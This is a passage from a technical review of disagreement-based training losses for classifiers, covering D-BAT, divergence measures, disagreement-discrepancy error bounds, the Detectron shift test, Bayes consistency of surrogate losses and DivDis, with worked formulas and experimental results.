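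Minimising the loss for the opposite label works much better than maximising the loss for the reference's label. In a two-class task, this means minimising $-\ln(1-p)$, which is D-BAT's loss when the reference is certain. Both versions penalise "camel", but the gradient of the minimised one is $p$, so it is largest on pictures where the models agree. It is 0.99 when the main model gives "camel" a probability of 0.99, and shrinks to 0.01 when that probability falls to 0.01. The loss also cannot fall below zero.

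In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) extended the opposite label to tasks with more than two classes. Their target assigns probability 0 to the class the reference model predicts and an equal share to each of the others, and the main model minimises its cross-entropy with that target. With three classes, the loss has a minimum of 0.693, which it reaches when the main model gives 0 to the reference's class and 0.5 to each of the other two. The loss therefore trains the main model to rule out the reference's class without favouring any of the alternatives. They describe the loss as stable to optimise.

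### When the main model's prediction comes first

Swapping the order of the predictions gives

$$H(p,q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The logarithms now contain only the reference model's probabilities, which are fixed. For $q=0.95$, the formula is a weighted average of two constants, 0.051 for "camel" and 2.996 for "cow". The main model gets the highest value by putting all its probability on "cow". The gradient is

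$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}H(p,q)=-p(1-p)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Maximising $H(p,q)$ always pushes the main model towards the class to which the reference model assigns lower probability, whatever the main model currently predicts. If the reference model assigns both classes equal probability, maximising $H(p,q)$ has no effect.

The value cannot exceed 2.996 in this example, but the limit depends on the reference model's confidence. It rises to 6.9 for a reference at 0.999 and becomes infinite if the reference gives one class zero probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes the gradient small when the main model is confident. Its size falls from 0.74 at $p=0.5$ to 0.03 at $p=0.99$, so a main model that is already confident in the reference's answer will be slow to move away from it.

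KL divergence in this order is no longer equivalent to cross-entropy. It equals $H(p,q)$ minus $H(p)$, the entropy of the main model's own prediction, and training can change that entropy. Maximising the divergence therefore rewards certainty as well as disagreement. Writing $z_g$ for the reference model's logit, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=p(1-p)(z-z_g).$$

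Maximising this divergence again pushes the main model towards confident agreement whenever it is more certain of "camel" than the reference, because the gradient is then positive. For $q=0.95$, the divergence is zero at $p=0.95$ and rises to 2.996 as $p$ approaches 0 and to 0.051 as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent from $p=0.99$ leads to the much lower peak at $p=1$, because reaching the higher one would mean first reducing the divergence to zero at $p=0.95$.

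### Jensen–Shannon divergence and D-BAT's loss

The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves the problem of unlimited reward because it is bounded. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) explains it as mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose we toss a fair coin to pick one of two models, then draw a class at random from that model's prediction. The divergence measures how much the class reveals about which model we picked. The class can reveal at most the result of the coin toss, which contains $\ln 2$ nats of information, so the divergence has the limit of 0.693 given earlier.

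The same limit applies to a formula that *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* uses to train several heads on satellite images. The formula is the mean KL divergence from each head's prediction to the heads' average prediction. With $K$ heads, the probability of a class under any one head is at most $K$ times its average probability, so the mean divergence cannot exceed $\ln K$.

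However, the limit doesn't prevent the push towards confident agreement. With a frozen reference, the gradient is $\tfrac12 p(1-p)(z-z_m)$, where $z_m$ is the logit of the two models' average prediction. For $q=0.95$ and $p=0.99$, the average is 0.97 and the gradient is +0.006, so the main model again becomes surer of "camel". The divergence approaches 0.018 as the main model becomes certain of "camel", and 0.593 as it becomes certain of the other class.

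This behaviour is common to all f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence in both orders, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* defines them by averaging a convex function of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Every f-divergence is zero when the predictions match and never negative. In a two-class task with a fixed reference, it never falls as $p$ moves away from $q$ in either direction, so maximising it is a poor way to choose which direction the main model should move.

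D-BAT's loss avoids this because it depends on the probability of drawing different classes from the two predictions, which, unlike a distance, is not lowest when the predictions match. With $q=0.95$, that probability is 0.095 for an exact copy and falls to 0.05 for a main model certain of "camel". Minimising the loss therefore always pushes the main model towards the reference's less likely class. At $p=0.99$, this push is about five times as strong as the one from maximising $H(p,q)$, because the logarithm in the loss magnifies changes when the probability of drawing different classes is small.

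The table compares the objectives for a reference model with $q=0.95$. The last column shows how strongly each objective pushes the main model's logit when $p=0.99$. A positive number means that the objective makes the main model more certain of the answer on which the two models already agree.

| Training objective | Limit | Direction of push | Effect on confidence | Push at $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
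| Maximise $H(q,p)$ or $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\Vert p)$ | None | Away from $q$ on either side | Towards certainty in either class, with ever larger logits | +0.040 |
| Maximise cross-entropy with the reference's predicted class | None | Away from the reference's class | Towards certainty in the other class, with ever larger logits | −0.010 |
| Maximise $H(p,q)$ | At most 2.996 | Towards the reference's less likely class | Towards certainty in that class | −0.029 |
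| Maximise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\Vert q)$ | At most 2.996 | Away from $q$ on either side | Towards certainty in either class | +0.016 |
| Maximise Jensen–Shannon divergence | At most 0.593 here, and 0.693 for any $q$ | Away from $q$ on either side | Towards certainty in either class | +0.006 |
| Minimise D-BAT's loss | At least 0.051 | Towards the reference's less likely class | Towards certainty in that class | −0.151 |

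A high divergence is also a poor indicator of how often two models give different answers. If two models assign "camel" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their answers differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. At 0.95 and 0.99 their answers are the same, but the divergence is 0.041, about fifty times larger. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (Johnson and Zhang, 2023) compared the two kinds of measure on networks trained repeatedly on the same data. It found that KL divergence and the disagreement rate can behave very differently when the networks are not confident, as with image networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

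### A test with 100 networks

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) compared maximised cross-entropy with maximised KL divergence in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*. This short paper came before the group's study of generated images and used the same design, with 100 ResNet-18 networks in each ensemble. The easy cue was again ethnicity for the faces in UTKFace and colour for the shapes in ColorDSprites.

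Of the other three disagreement terms, one was adapted from DivDis and two measured the distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the disagreement data were real images with new combinations of features. Accuracy is the networks' average on held-out images like those in the training data.

| Disagreement term | Faces: accuracy | Faces: networks using another cue | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: networks using another cue |
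|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 19 | 79.1 | 10 |
| DivDis | 90.3 | 8 | 74.4 | 9 |
| Absolute distance | 70.5 | 37 | 62.1 | 33 |
| Squared distance | 69.8 | 38 | 68.3 | 22 |
| KL divergence | 60.4 | 41 | 58.3 | 32 |

KL divergence spread the networks over more cues than cross-entropy did, but it reduced accuracy much more. A change of cue alone would not explain this drop, because every cue predicts the label in these held-out images. A network that switched from ethnicity to gender could still classify them correctly if it had learned to recognise gender well. An average accuracy of 60.4% is only about ten points above chance on a two-class task, which suggests that many of the networks no longer performed the task properly.

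The damage also makes the count of cues less reliable. The researchers tested each network on a separate set of images for every cue and assigned it to the cue with the highest accuracy, so even a network that had learned nothing useful was assigned a cue. Accuracy in the KL ensemble for faces had a standard deviation of 24 points, so some of its networks probably scored below chance. Part of the apparent variety may therefore come from damaged networks that happened to do slightly better on one test set.

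On the faces, the networks could become more varied without large losses. When the researchers used as many disagreement images as training images, the share of cross-entropy networks relying on another cue rose from 19% to 39%, and their accuracy stayed at 90.2%. Among the KL networks, the share reached 45%, with an accuracy of 60.3%. On the coloured shapes, the extra images hardly helped, and 90% of the cross-entropy networks still relied on colour.

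### How much of the gap comes from the measure?

Scimeca and colleagues trained all 100 networks together, so both predictions in every pair could change. Cross-entropy and KL divergence should give the same result with a frozen reference model, but that doesn't apply here. The entropy that separates them was not constant, and the networks could increase the KL divergence by becoming more certain. The cross-entropy term also used only the other network's predicted class, whereas the KL term used all its probabilities.

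The terms are also hard to compare because they are scaled differently. The short paper sums the cross-entropy and KL terms over all ordered pairs of networks (9,900 pairs for 100 networks), but averages the two distance terms over the networks. It doesn't report the weight on any of the terms, so KL divergence may have done more damage simply because its term was larger relative to the loss on the labels.

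In their longer follow-up paper, Scimeca and colleagues averaged the terms over pairs and tuned a separate weight for each one. They tried weights from 0.001 to 10 and looked for the point where the accuracy and diversity curves crossed. The weight they chose for KL divergence was a fifth of the weight for cross-entropy on the shapes (0.1 versus 0.5) and a tenth on the faces (0.2 versus 2.0).

With real disagreement images, accuracy on the faces was 86.5% for cross-entropy and 81.8% for KL divergence, so the gap fell from 30 points to less than 5. On the shapes it fell from about 21 points to 4. KL divergence also no longer produced more variety on the faces, where 24% of its networks relied on another cue, compared with 29% for cross-entropy. The longer paper used different versions of both datasets, so the new weights may not explain the whole change, but they are still the most likely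 explanation. The original figures are therefore weak evidence that KL divergence is inherently more harmful.

The ranking reversed on a third dataset, the celebrity photographs of CelebA, when the disagreement images were real. Accuracy was 81.2% with KL divergence and 75.1% with cross-entropy. With generated images, cross-entropy again had the higher accuracy, at 74.5% compared with 67.2% for KL divergence. Both terms lowered accuracy on this dataset, yet hardly any networks in these ensembles stopped relying on pale skin, the easy cue.

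These results don't show what would happen to a single main model trained against one frozen reference. Each network in the experiment was trained against 99 others that were also changing. It could not disagree with all of them by giving the opposite answer, because the task had only two classes and the other networks disagreed among themselves.

### A comparison with frozen language models

Yunis compared versions of a diversity term in a setting closer to the frozen case, using ensembles of small language models, which predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Each new model trained after the earlier ones were finished. At every step, one earlier model was drawn at random, and the diversity term measured the distance between the new model's prediction and the average of the two models' predictions. One version used Jensen–Shannon divergence, another used squared error, and a third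 considered only the probability of the correct next word.

Yunis trained the models on a collection of simple stories and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, which use similar words but cover different topics. An ensemble of ordinary models had a cross-entropy of 7.68 on the articles, where lower is better. The ensembles trained with Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error both scored 7.69, and the version limited to the correct word scored 7.66. The uncertainty in each figure was 0.01 or 0.02, so none of the terms made a clear difference. Scores for whole ensembles could hide some harm to individual models.

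Yunis suspects that the models satisfied the diversity term in ways that had little to do with learning new features. A language model spreads its probability over very many possible continuations, so there are many ways to increase a divergence without changing anything important. The version that considered only the correct word was an attempt to rule out these solutions. Yunis also points out that the term rewards the new model for moving away from the earlier one even when the earlier one is correct. A different measure of distance would not solve this problem.

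## Does optimising a disagreement loss produce real disagreement?

A developer who trains a main model to disagree with a reference model usually wants the two to predict different classes. The disagreement rate measures this directly, but it changes only when a prediction flips, so gradient descent needs a surrogate loss. If both models predict "camel" for a picture and the main model's probability for "camel" falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the disagreement rate stays the same but the surrogate loss falls. The surrogate loss can therefore be low even when the models rarely predict different classes.

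Whether training produces real disagreement matters most in two kinds of test that use disagreement to learn about the reference model. One bounds the reference model's error on unlabelled data, and the other detects when new data differ too much from the training data. In both, the model trained to disagree is used only for the test, so its accuracy matters less than in D-BAT. But the test can fail if training misses disagreement it could have found.

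### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg train the main model to agree with the reference on the training data and disagree with it elsewhere. They measure success by the disagreement discrepancy, which is the disagreement rate on the disagreement data $U$ minus the disagreement rate on the training data $T$:

$$\Delta(g,f)=\delta_U(g,f)-\delta_T(g,f).$$

A main model that disagrees with the reference on 45% of $U$ and 5% of $T$ has a discrepancy of 0.40. One that disagrees with it on every input has a discrepancy of zero, so indiscriminate disagreement does not raise the discrepancy. Papers on these tests call the main model a "critic".

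The discrepancy leads to an error bound much like the one behind D-BAT. With $h^*$ again as the correct labelling, the reference model's error on $U$ equals its error on $T$ plus $\Delta(g,h^*)$. A developer can measure the error on $T$ with held-out labelled examples, but not $\Delta(g,h^*)$, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace $h^*$ with a main model $f$ trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If $\Delta(g,h^*)$ is no larger than $\Delta(g,f)$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

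$$\mathrm{err}_U(g)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_T(g)+\Delta(g,f)+\sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\eta)}{2nm}}.$$

The first two terms are estimated from $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled held-out examples, and the last allows for sampling error. If the reference model has an error of 4% on the training distribution and the discrepancy is 0.40, the bound is 44% before this allowance. For $\eta=0.01$, the allowance is 5.7 percentage points with 10,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. With 68 unlabelled images, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, it is at least 18 points.

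The bound depends on the assumption that the correct labelling is not the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that nobody chose the correct labels to make the reference model perform badly, so a search for labels on which it does perform badly should find a discrepancy at least as large as the correct labels give. Rosenfeld and Garg use only linear main models, because very flexible networks give uninformative bounds. These linear models take as input either the reference model's internal features or its raw class scores. The class scores contain less information, which gives a tighter bound but makes the assumption riskier.

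Across 11 image datasets, the version based on class scores gave a valid bound in 98.9% of cases, and its predicted accuracy was off by 15 points on average. Four methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence were closer, with average errors of 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased estimate.

These figures exclude reference models from domain-adversarial training, which penalises a network for learning features that distinguish the training data from the unlabelled data. For those models, the bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this problem. A main model with a large discrepancy can also be used to detect where an input came from, because it disagrees with the reference mostly on $U$. If the discrepancy is 0.40 and both sources are equally common, guessing the source from whether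 the two models disagree is right 70% of the time. Training that removes the features needed for this detection also makes a large discrepancy harder to find, even if the reference model makes many errors on the new data.

### Detecting a harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues use disagreement to decide whether a deployed model can still be trusted on new data. Their test, the Detectron, takes a small batch of new inputs and trains models to fit the training labels while contradicting the deployed model on that batch. They run the same procedure on 100 batches of unseen inputs from the original source. The test reports a shift if the disagreement rate on the new batch is higher than on 95% of those batches, which sets the false alarm rate at about 5%.

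Disagreement on shifted data must be compared with disagreement on unshifted data because a flexible model can eventually memorise a batch and contradict the deployed model on all of it. In an experiment with small photographs, the gap between the two rates was largest after about 50 training steps. With much longer training, both rates approached 100% and the test could no longer distinguish shifted from unshifted data. To limit memorisation, the method stops training early if accuracy on held-out examples from the original source falls by more than 5%. It also sets the disagreement weight to $1/(m+1)$ for a batch of $m$ inputs. If each correct training label counts as 1, contradicting the deployed model on the entire batch then counts for less than one correct label.

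A single main model may not find every possible disagreement. The Detectron therefore trains up to five in turn, each on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. It counts an input as a disagreement if any of them disagrees with the deployed model.

With ten tissue images from a new hospital, the Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. The gap was smaller on a close recreation of the CIFAR-10 photographs (37% against 33%) and with ten patients from a heart-disease dataset (24% against 15%). On the heart-disease data, a version of the Detectron that measures the uncertainty of the models' combined prediction reached 45%. The advantage of counting disagreements also depended on having few samples. With 50 patients, this method detected 82% of shifts, while a classifier trained to distinguish the two datasets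 detected 98%.

If training with a surrogate loss misses possible disagreements, both tests understate the risk. The error bound comes out too low, and the Detectron is less likely to report a shift.

### What Bayes consistency requires

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) examines whether minimising the surrogate losses used in these tests also maximises the discrepancy, a property called Bayes consistency. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for every pair of data distributions, any sequence of main models whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has a discrepancy that approaches its maximum.

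The definition of consistency assumes unlimited data and a main model that can represent any function. It doesn't cover whether gradient descent will reach the minimum or how well a linear model will perform. Consistency is therefore a minimum requirement. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data may produce too little disagreement.

Because the main model can be any function, we can work out its best prediction for each input separately. Let $a$ be the density of the training data at one input, or roughly how common such inputs are in that data. Let $b$ be the density of the disagreement data there, multiplied by the disagreement weight $\alpha$. Suppose the training label and the reference model both say "camel". A main model that predicts another class gains $b$ and loses $a$, so it should disagree when $b > a$ and agree when $a > b$.

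If an input occurs in only one of the datasets, the right answer is obvious and all the losses discussed below give it, so they differ only where the datasets overlap. In the domino images, for example, half of the disagreement data repeat combinations from the training data, and each repeated combination makes up half of the training data but a quarter of the disagreement data. With $\alpha=1$, $a$ is twice $b$ for these combinations, and the main model should agree with the reference.

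### Three losses on overlapping data

All three surrogates use ordinary cross-entropy to reward agreement on the training data. Write $y$ for the reference model's predicted class, $p_c$ for the main model's probability for class $c$, $s_c$ for its raw score and $K$ for the number of classes. The disagreement losses, with that of Marchant and colleagues last, are

$$\ell_{\text{Rosenfeld–Garg}}=\ln\Big(1+e^{\,s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}s_c}\Big),$$

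$$\ell_{\text{Ginsberg}}=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq y}\ln p_c,$$

$$\ell_{\text{Marchant}}=-\ln(1-p_y).$$

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the score for the class the reference model predicts with the average score for the other classes. Ginsberg's loss favours spreading probability evenly over the other classes, and Marchant's depends only on the probability of the class the reference predicts.

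For Marchant's loss, the total at one input is $-a\ln p_y-b\ln(1-p_y)$. Its derivative with respect to $p_y$ is $-a/p_y+b/(1-p_y)$, which is zero at

$$p_y=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

This probability is above one half exactly when $a$ is larger than $b$. For the repeated dominoes it is 2/3, so the main model agrees with the reference, but less confidently than it would after ordinary training. The lower confidence matters little in a model that nobody will deploy.

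With Ginsberg's loss, the total is a cross-entropy whose target gives weight $a$ to the reference's class and $b/(K-1)$ to each of the others. The best prediction divides the probability in the same proportions:

$$p_y=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad p_c=\frac{b}{(K-1)(a+b)}\quad\text{for each other class.}$$

The reference's class gets the same probability as before, but the other $K-1$ classes split the rest evenly. "Camel" therefore stays the most probable class whenever $a$ is larger than $b/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the main model predicts the same class as the reference for every ratio $a/b$ between 1/9 and 1, although disagreeing would give a higher discrepancy. For instance, if $b$ is four times $a$, "camel" gets 0.2 and each of the other nine classes gets 0.089. The main model still predicts "camel", even though disagreement would gain four times as much as it loses.

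Rosenfeld and Garg's loss has the same problem over a narrower range. In the form that Marchant's group analysed, a model that minimises the loss still gives the reference's answer when $a/b$ is between $K/(2K-2)$ and 1, which is 0.56 to 1 for ten classes.

| Number of classes | Ratios $a/b$ at which Rosenfeld and Garg's loss wrongly keeps the reference's answer | Ratios $a/b$ at which Ginsberg's loss does so |
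|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

With two classes, there is only one alternative to the reference's answer, so the remaining probability can't be split. All three formulas then reduce to the same loss, which is Bayes consistent. The inconsistency that Marchant and colleagues proved for the two older losses applies only to tasks with three or more classes.

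### Which decision rule the theorem covers

Marchant's loss determines the probability of the reference's class but not how the main model divides the rest. In the ten-class example, if $b$ is four times as large as $a$, the reference's class, "camel", gets 0.2. If the remaining 0.8 all goes to "horse", the main model predicts "horse" and disagrees with the reference. If the main model splits the 0.8 evenly, each other class gets 0.089 and it still predicts "camel". Both predictions have the lowest possible loss, so a sequence of main models could reach the minimum without ever disagreeing on such inputs.

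Marchant and colleagues state their consistency theorem for any number of classes and for the usual decision rule, where a classifier predicts its most probable class. However, the proof in their appendix replaces the condition that the reference's class is the most probable with the condition that its probability is above one half. These conditions are equivalent only with two classes. With three or more, the proof covers a different rule, in which the main model keeps the reference's class if its probability exceeds one half and otherwise predicts another class. Under the usual rule, the even split is a counterexample to the theorem whenever $a/b$ is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1.

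This weakens the theoretical case for preferring the new loss to Ginsberg's. Both losses give the same $p_y$ when the label matches the reference's answer, so under the one-half rule both disagree at the right inputs. Under the usual rule, Ginsberg's loss always fails in the range given above, while whether Marchant's loss fails depends on which of its many equally good solutions training reaches. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives the wrong answer under either rule. With ten classes, the one-half rule would make it disagree until $a$ was 1.8 times $b$, which is too often.

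A developer could apply the one-half rule in either test, because the reference model's answer is available for every input. When the probability of that answer is below one half, the main model would predict the most probable other class.

Judging by the gradients, the new loss should often work better even without this change. Suppose the main model gives 0.7 to "camel", 0.2 to "cow" and 0.1 to "horse", and the reference model predicts "camel". Both losses push the score for "camel" down with a strength of 0.7. Ginsberg's loss pushes "cow" up with a strength of 0.3 and "horse" with 0.4, which brings their scores closer together. Marchant's loss pushes "cow" up with 0.47 and "horse" with 0.23, which increases the lead of "cow". This makes "cow" more likely to overtake "camel", although the loss doesn't guarantee it.

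### Does the new loss find more disagreement?

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original loss and their own. They compared the two on 130 combinations of a dataset shift and a reference model, using linear main models on the class scores. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the combinations. For reference models from domain-adversarial training, it also reduced the number of invalid error bounds from 13 to 6. With both losses, however, bounds that were supposed to fail only very rarely failed more often than that.

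In a second experiment on eight datasets, the group included Ginsberg's loss and altered some of the unlabelled images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, to make the bounds misleadingly low. The new loss gave the largest of the three discrepancies in 87.5% of cases with unaltered images and in every case when half of the images were altered.

A larger discrepancy makes a bound more likely to hold, but not necessarily more accurate. On pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the reference model was wrong 32% of the time. Ginsberg's loss gave an upper bound of 28.1% on the error, which was too low. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave 47.9%, and the new loss gave 76.9%. Both of these bounds are valid, but a developer who saw the 76.9% figure would think the reference model much worse than it was. These figures come from single runs, and Marchant's group warns against drawing strong conclusions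 from individual cases.

None of the losses reliably produced a valid error bound when images were altered. On another version of CIFAR-10, altering half of the images raised the reference model's error from 9.3% to 35.7%, but the highest of the three bounds was only 28.5%. A better loss cannot help if the linear main models cannot represent a labelling that disagrees with the reference model as much as the correct labelling does.

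The group also tested the new loss in the Detectron on the heart-disease data. Ginsberg's original experiment had two classes, for which the losses are identical, so they used five levels of severity instead. They measured the probability that the test gives a higher score to a shifted batch than to an unshifted one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| Patients in the new batch | Ginsberg's loss | Marchant's loss |
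|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The differences are statistically significant at every batch size, and the gain with ten patients is large enough to matter in practice. But the evidence comes from one small dataset, and the main models were decision trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 results complicate the comparison with their loss. They tested $-\ln(1-p_y)$, written in terms of raw scores, which is what D-BAT's loss becomes when the reference is certain of its answer. They found the opposite ranking. Their own loss gave a slightly larger discrepancy on average, and the difference was statistically significant. They also noticed that the D-BAT formula did very well on some shifts but less well overall.

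The experiments used the same kind of main model and largely the same data, so the choice of loss alone cannot explain the reversal. One possible reason is rounding error, which can be severe in this formula when the main model is almost certain of the reference's class. Marchant's group computed its loss in logarithmic form to avoid this, but Rosenfeld and Garg do not describe how they computed theirs. Until someone reruns both versions side by side, the 80% figure is good evidence for the new loss as Marchant's group implemented it, but weaker evidence for the formula itself.

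### When the two goals compete

Overlapping data also cause a problem that no surrogate loss can remove. Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that the main model has to agree with the reference on training inputs and disagree with it on very similar unlabelled ones. Where both kinds of input are equally common, agreeing and disagreeing give the same discrepancy, so the objective favours neither. They argue that this makes training unstable and produces main models that disagree more than necessary, which makes the error bound too pessimistic.

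This was tested on 4,000 artificial two-dimensional datasets with varying overlap. As the overlap increased, main models trained in the usual way began to disagree with the reference even on the training distribution. They also still disagreed with it on much of the unlabelled data, although those data now closely resembled the reference's training examples.

Mishra and Liu's solution is to reduce the disagreement term where the datasets overlap. They train a second classifier to predict whether an input comes from the training data or the unlabelled data, then multiply the disagreement loss on each unlabelled input by the predicted probability that it comes from the unlabelled data. An input that looks just like the training data gets a low weight, while one that looks completely new keeps nearly its full weight. The agreement term stays at full strength, because if both terms were weakened,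 neither would have much effect on the main model.

If the datasets are the same size, $\alpha$ is 1 and the second classifier is perfect, that classifier gives an unlabelled input the probability $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the input's densities in the training and unlabelled data. This lowers the gain from disagreeing from $b$ to $b^2/(a+b)$, so disagreement is the ideal prediction only if the input is at least 1.62 times as common in the unlabelled data as in the training data. The method deliberately gives up some of the possible discrepancy, on the assumption that where the datasets overlap, the reference model is wrong no more often on the unlabelled data than on the training data.

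Mishra and Liu compared the resulting error bounds with Rosenfeld and Garg's, mostly on the same image datasets. For reference models trained without domain-adversarial methods, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. The share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, although the researchers had chosen an allowance intended to give a 1% failure rate. When the new bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by an average of 2.9 points.

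Marchant and colleagues cite this instability as a sign that the existing surrogates may be unsuitable, and they show that Mishra and Liu's loss is not Bayes consistent either. But the two groups want different things from the main model. Marchant's group wants the largest discrepancy it can find, because missing some of it could make a bound invalid. Mishra and Liu want to exclude disagreement that the correct labelling is unlikely to contain, because including it makes a bound needlessly loose. The larger discrepancy is safer for a developer who must not underestimate the error. A developer who needs a realistic estimate may prefer the smaller one, provided it would do no serious harm if a bound were occasionally a few points too optimistic.

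## How can two models differ without being opposites?

In a two-class task, a main model disagrees most with its reference by reversing every answer. Lee and colleagues object that such a model may not have learned anything new. If a background classifier predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, a copy that reverses its answers will disagree with it on every unlabelled picture, yet both rely only on the background. The training labels don't prevent this if the network can distinguish labelled pictures from unlabelled ones and reverse its answers only on the unlabelled ones.

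An animal classifier agrees with the background classifier whenever an animal stands on its usual background. If this is true of half of the unlabelled pictures, knowing one classifier's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, therefore trains models to be statistically independent instead of opposite.

### Training several heads at once

DivDis trains a single network with several heads, usually two. The shared part of the network turns a picture into a list of features, and each head turns those features into a prediction. Every training step uses a batch of labelled pictures and a batch of unlabelled ones from the setting where the developer wants to use the model. The network minimises

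$$\sum_i L(f_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)\;+\;\beta\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_i\,\|\,p_Y).$$

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labels. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled pictures, multiplied by the disagreement weight $\alpha$. The third compares $\bar p_i$, a head's average prediction on those pictures, with $p_Y$, the class proportions the developer expects.

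A training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because two batches pass through the network. Extra heads add little to this.

Lee and colleagues tracked training on a simple task with points on a plane, where either coordinate was enough to predict the training labels. For about 100 steps, both heads learned similar boundaries and their mutual information rose. It then fell until one head relied on the horizontal coordinate and the other on the vertical.

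### Why identical and opposite heads get the same penalty

The mutual information between two heads is

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of pictures for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures and each head predicts "cow" for 50 of them. The table shows three ways in which their answers could combine.

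| Pair of heads | Both "cow" | First "cow", second "camel" | First "camel", second "cow" | Both "camel" | Disagreement rate | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0.693 |
| Opposite | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0.693 |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |

For identical heads, two combinations of answers each have a share of 0.5, whereas independent heads would give each a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.693. Opposite heads give the same result because mutual information measures how well one answer predicts the other, not whether the answers match. For independent heads, every share is 0.25, so each logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

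In practice, DivDis computes these shares from the heads' probabilities instead of their predicted classes, which makes the mutual information smooth enough for gradient descent. For each picture, it multiplies the two heads' probabilities for every combination of classes, then averages the products over the batch.

A head that predicts "camel" for every unlabelled picture also has zero mutual information with any other head, because its answer never varies. The third term penalises such a head. If the developer expects equal numbers of cows and camels, the penalty is 0.693 for the constant head and zero for a head that predicts each class half the time.

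Even with this term, a head can reach a low loss without learning a useful feature. If the head gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled picture, the second and third terms are zero. They are also zero if the head copies the background classifier on bright pictures and reverses it on dark ones, as long as half the pictures are bright and brightness is unrelated to the background. Like D-BAT, the method depends on a real feature being easier for networks to learn than an arbitrary rule.

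Rewarding independence also works better on some disagreement data than on others. If 80 of the 100 animals stand on their usual background, the animal and background classifiers have a mutual information of 0.193, so the loss favours a second head that disagrees with the first more often than the animal classifier would. If none do, the two classifiers are exact opposites and get the largest possible penalty, even though D-BAT rewards this pair most.

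### Choosing a head with a few labels

Training leaves the developer with several classifier heads and no indication of which is right. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by how far apart the heads' predictions are, ask for labels on those with the most disagreement, and keep the head that is most accurate on them. They used 16 labels in most experiments.

Images on which two heads disagree are informative because they account for any difference in accuracy between the heads. In a two-class task, exactly one head is right on each of these images. On the digit and vehicle dominoes, labelling one such image was enough to identify the better head, whereas it took about 32 labels when the images were chosen at random.

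Random labels have the advantage that someone can collect them before training. Lee and colleagues also prove how many are enough. If the best of $N$ heads has an error rate lower than the next best by $\Delta$, the developer will choose it with probability at least $1-\eta$ after

$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\eta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels. For two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 36 labels. A gap of 10 points would require 877, but choosing wrongly would then matter less.

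The developer can also choose between heads without new labels by checking which part of a training image each head relies on. In the dominoes, heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. This works only if the developer already knows which part should matter.

### Results when the spurious feature is always right

In 2022, Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on three datasets after removing every training example whose spurious feature didn't match its label. In their version of Waterbirds, all the training birds appeared on matching backgrounds, while the unlabelled pictures included every combination of bird and background. They made four similar tasks from the celebrity photographs in CelebA. They also used MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature there is the presence of words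 such as "never", which are associated with contradiction.

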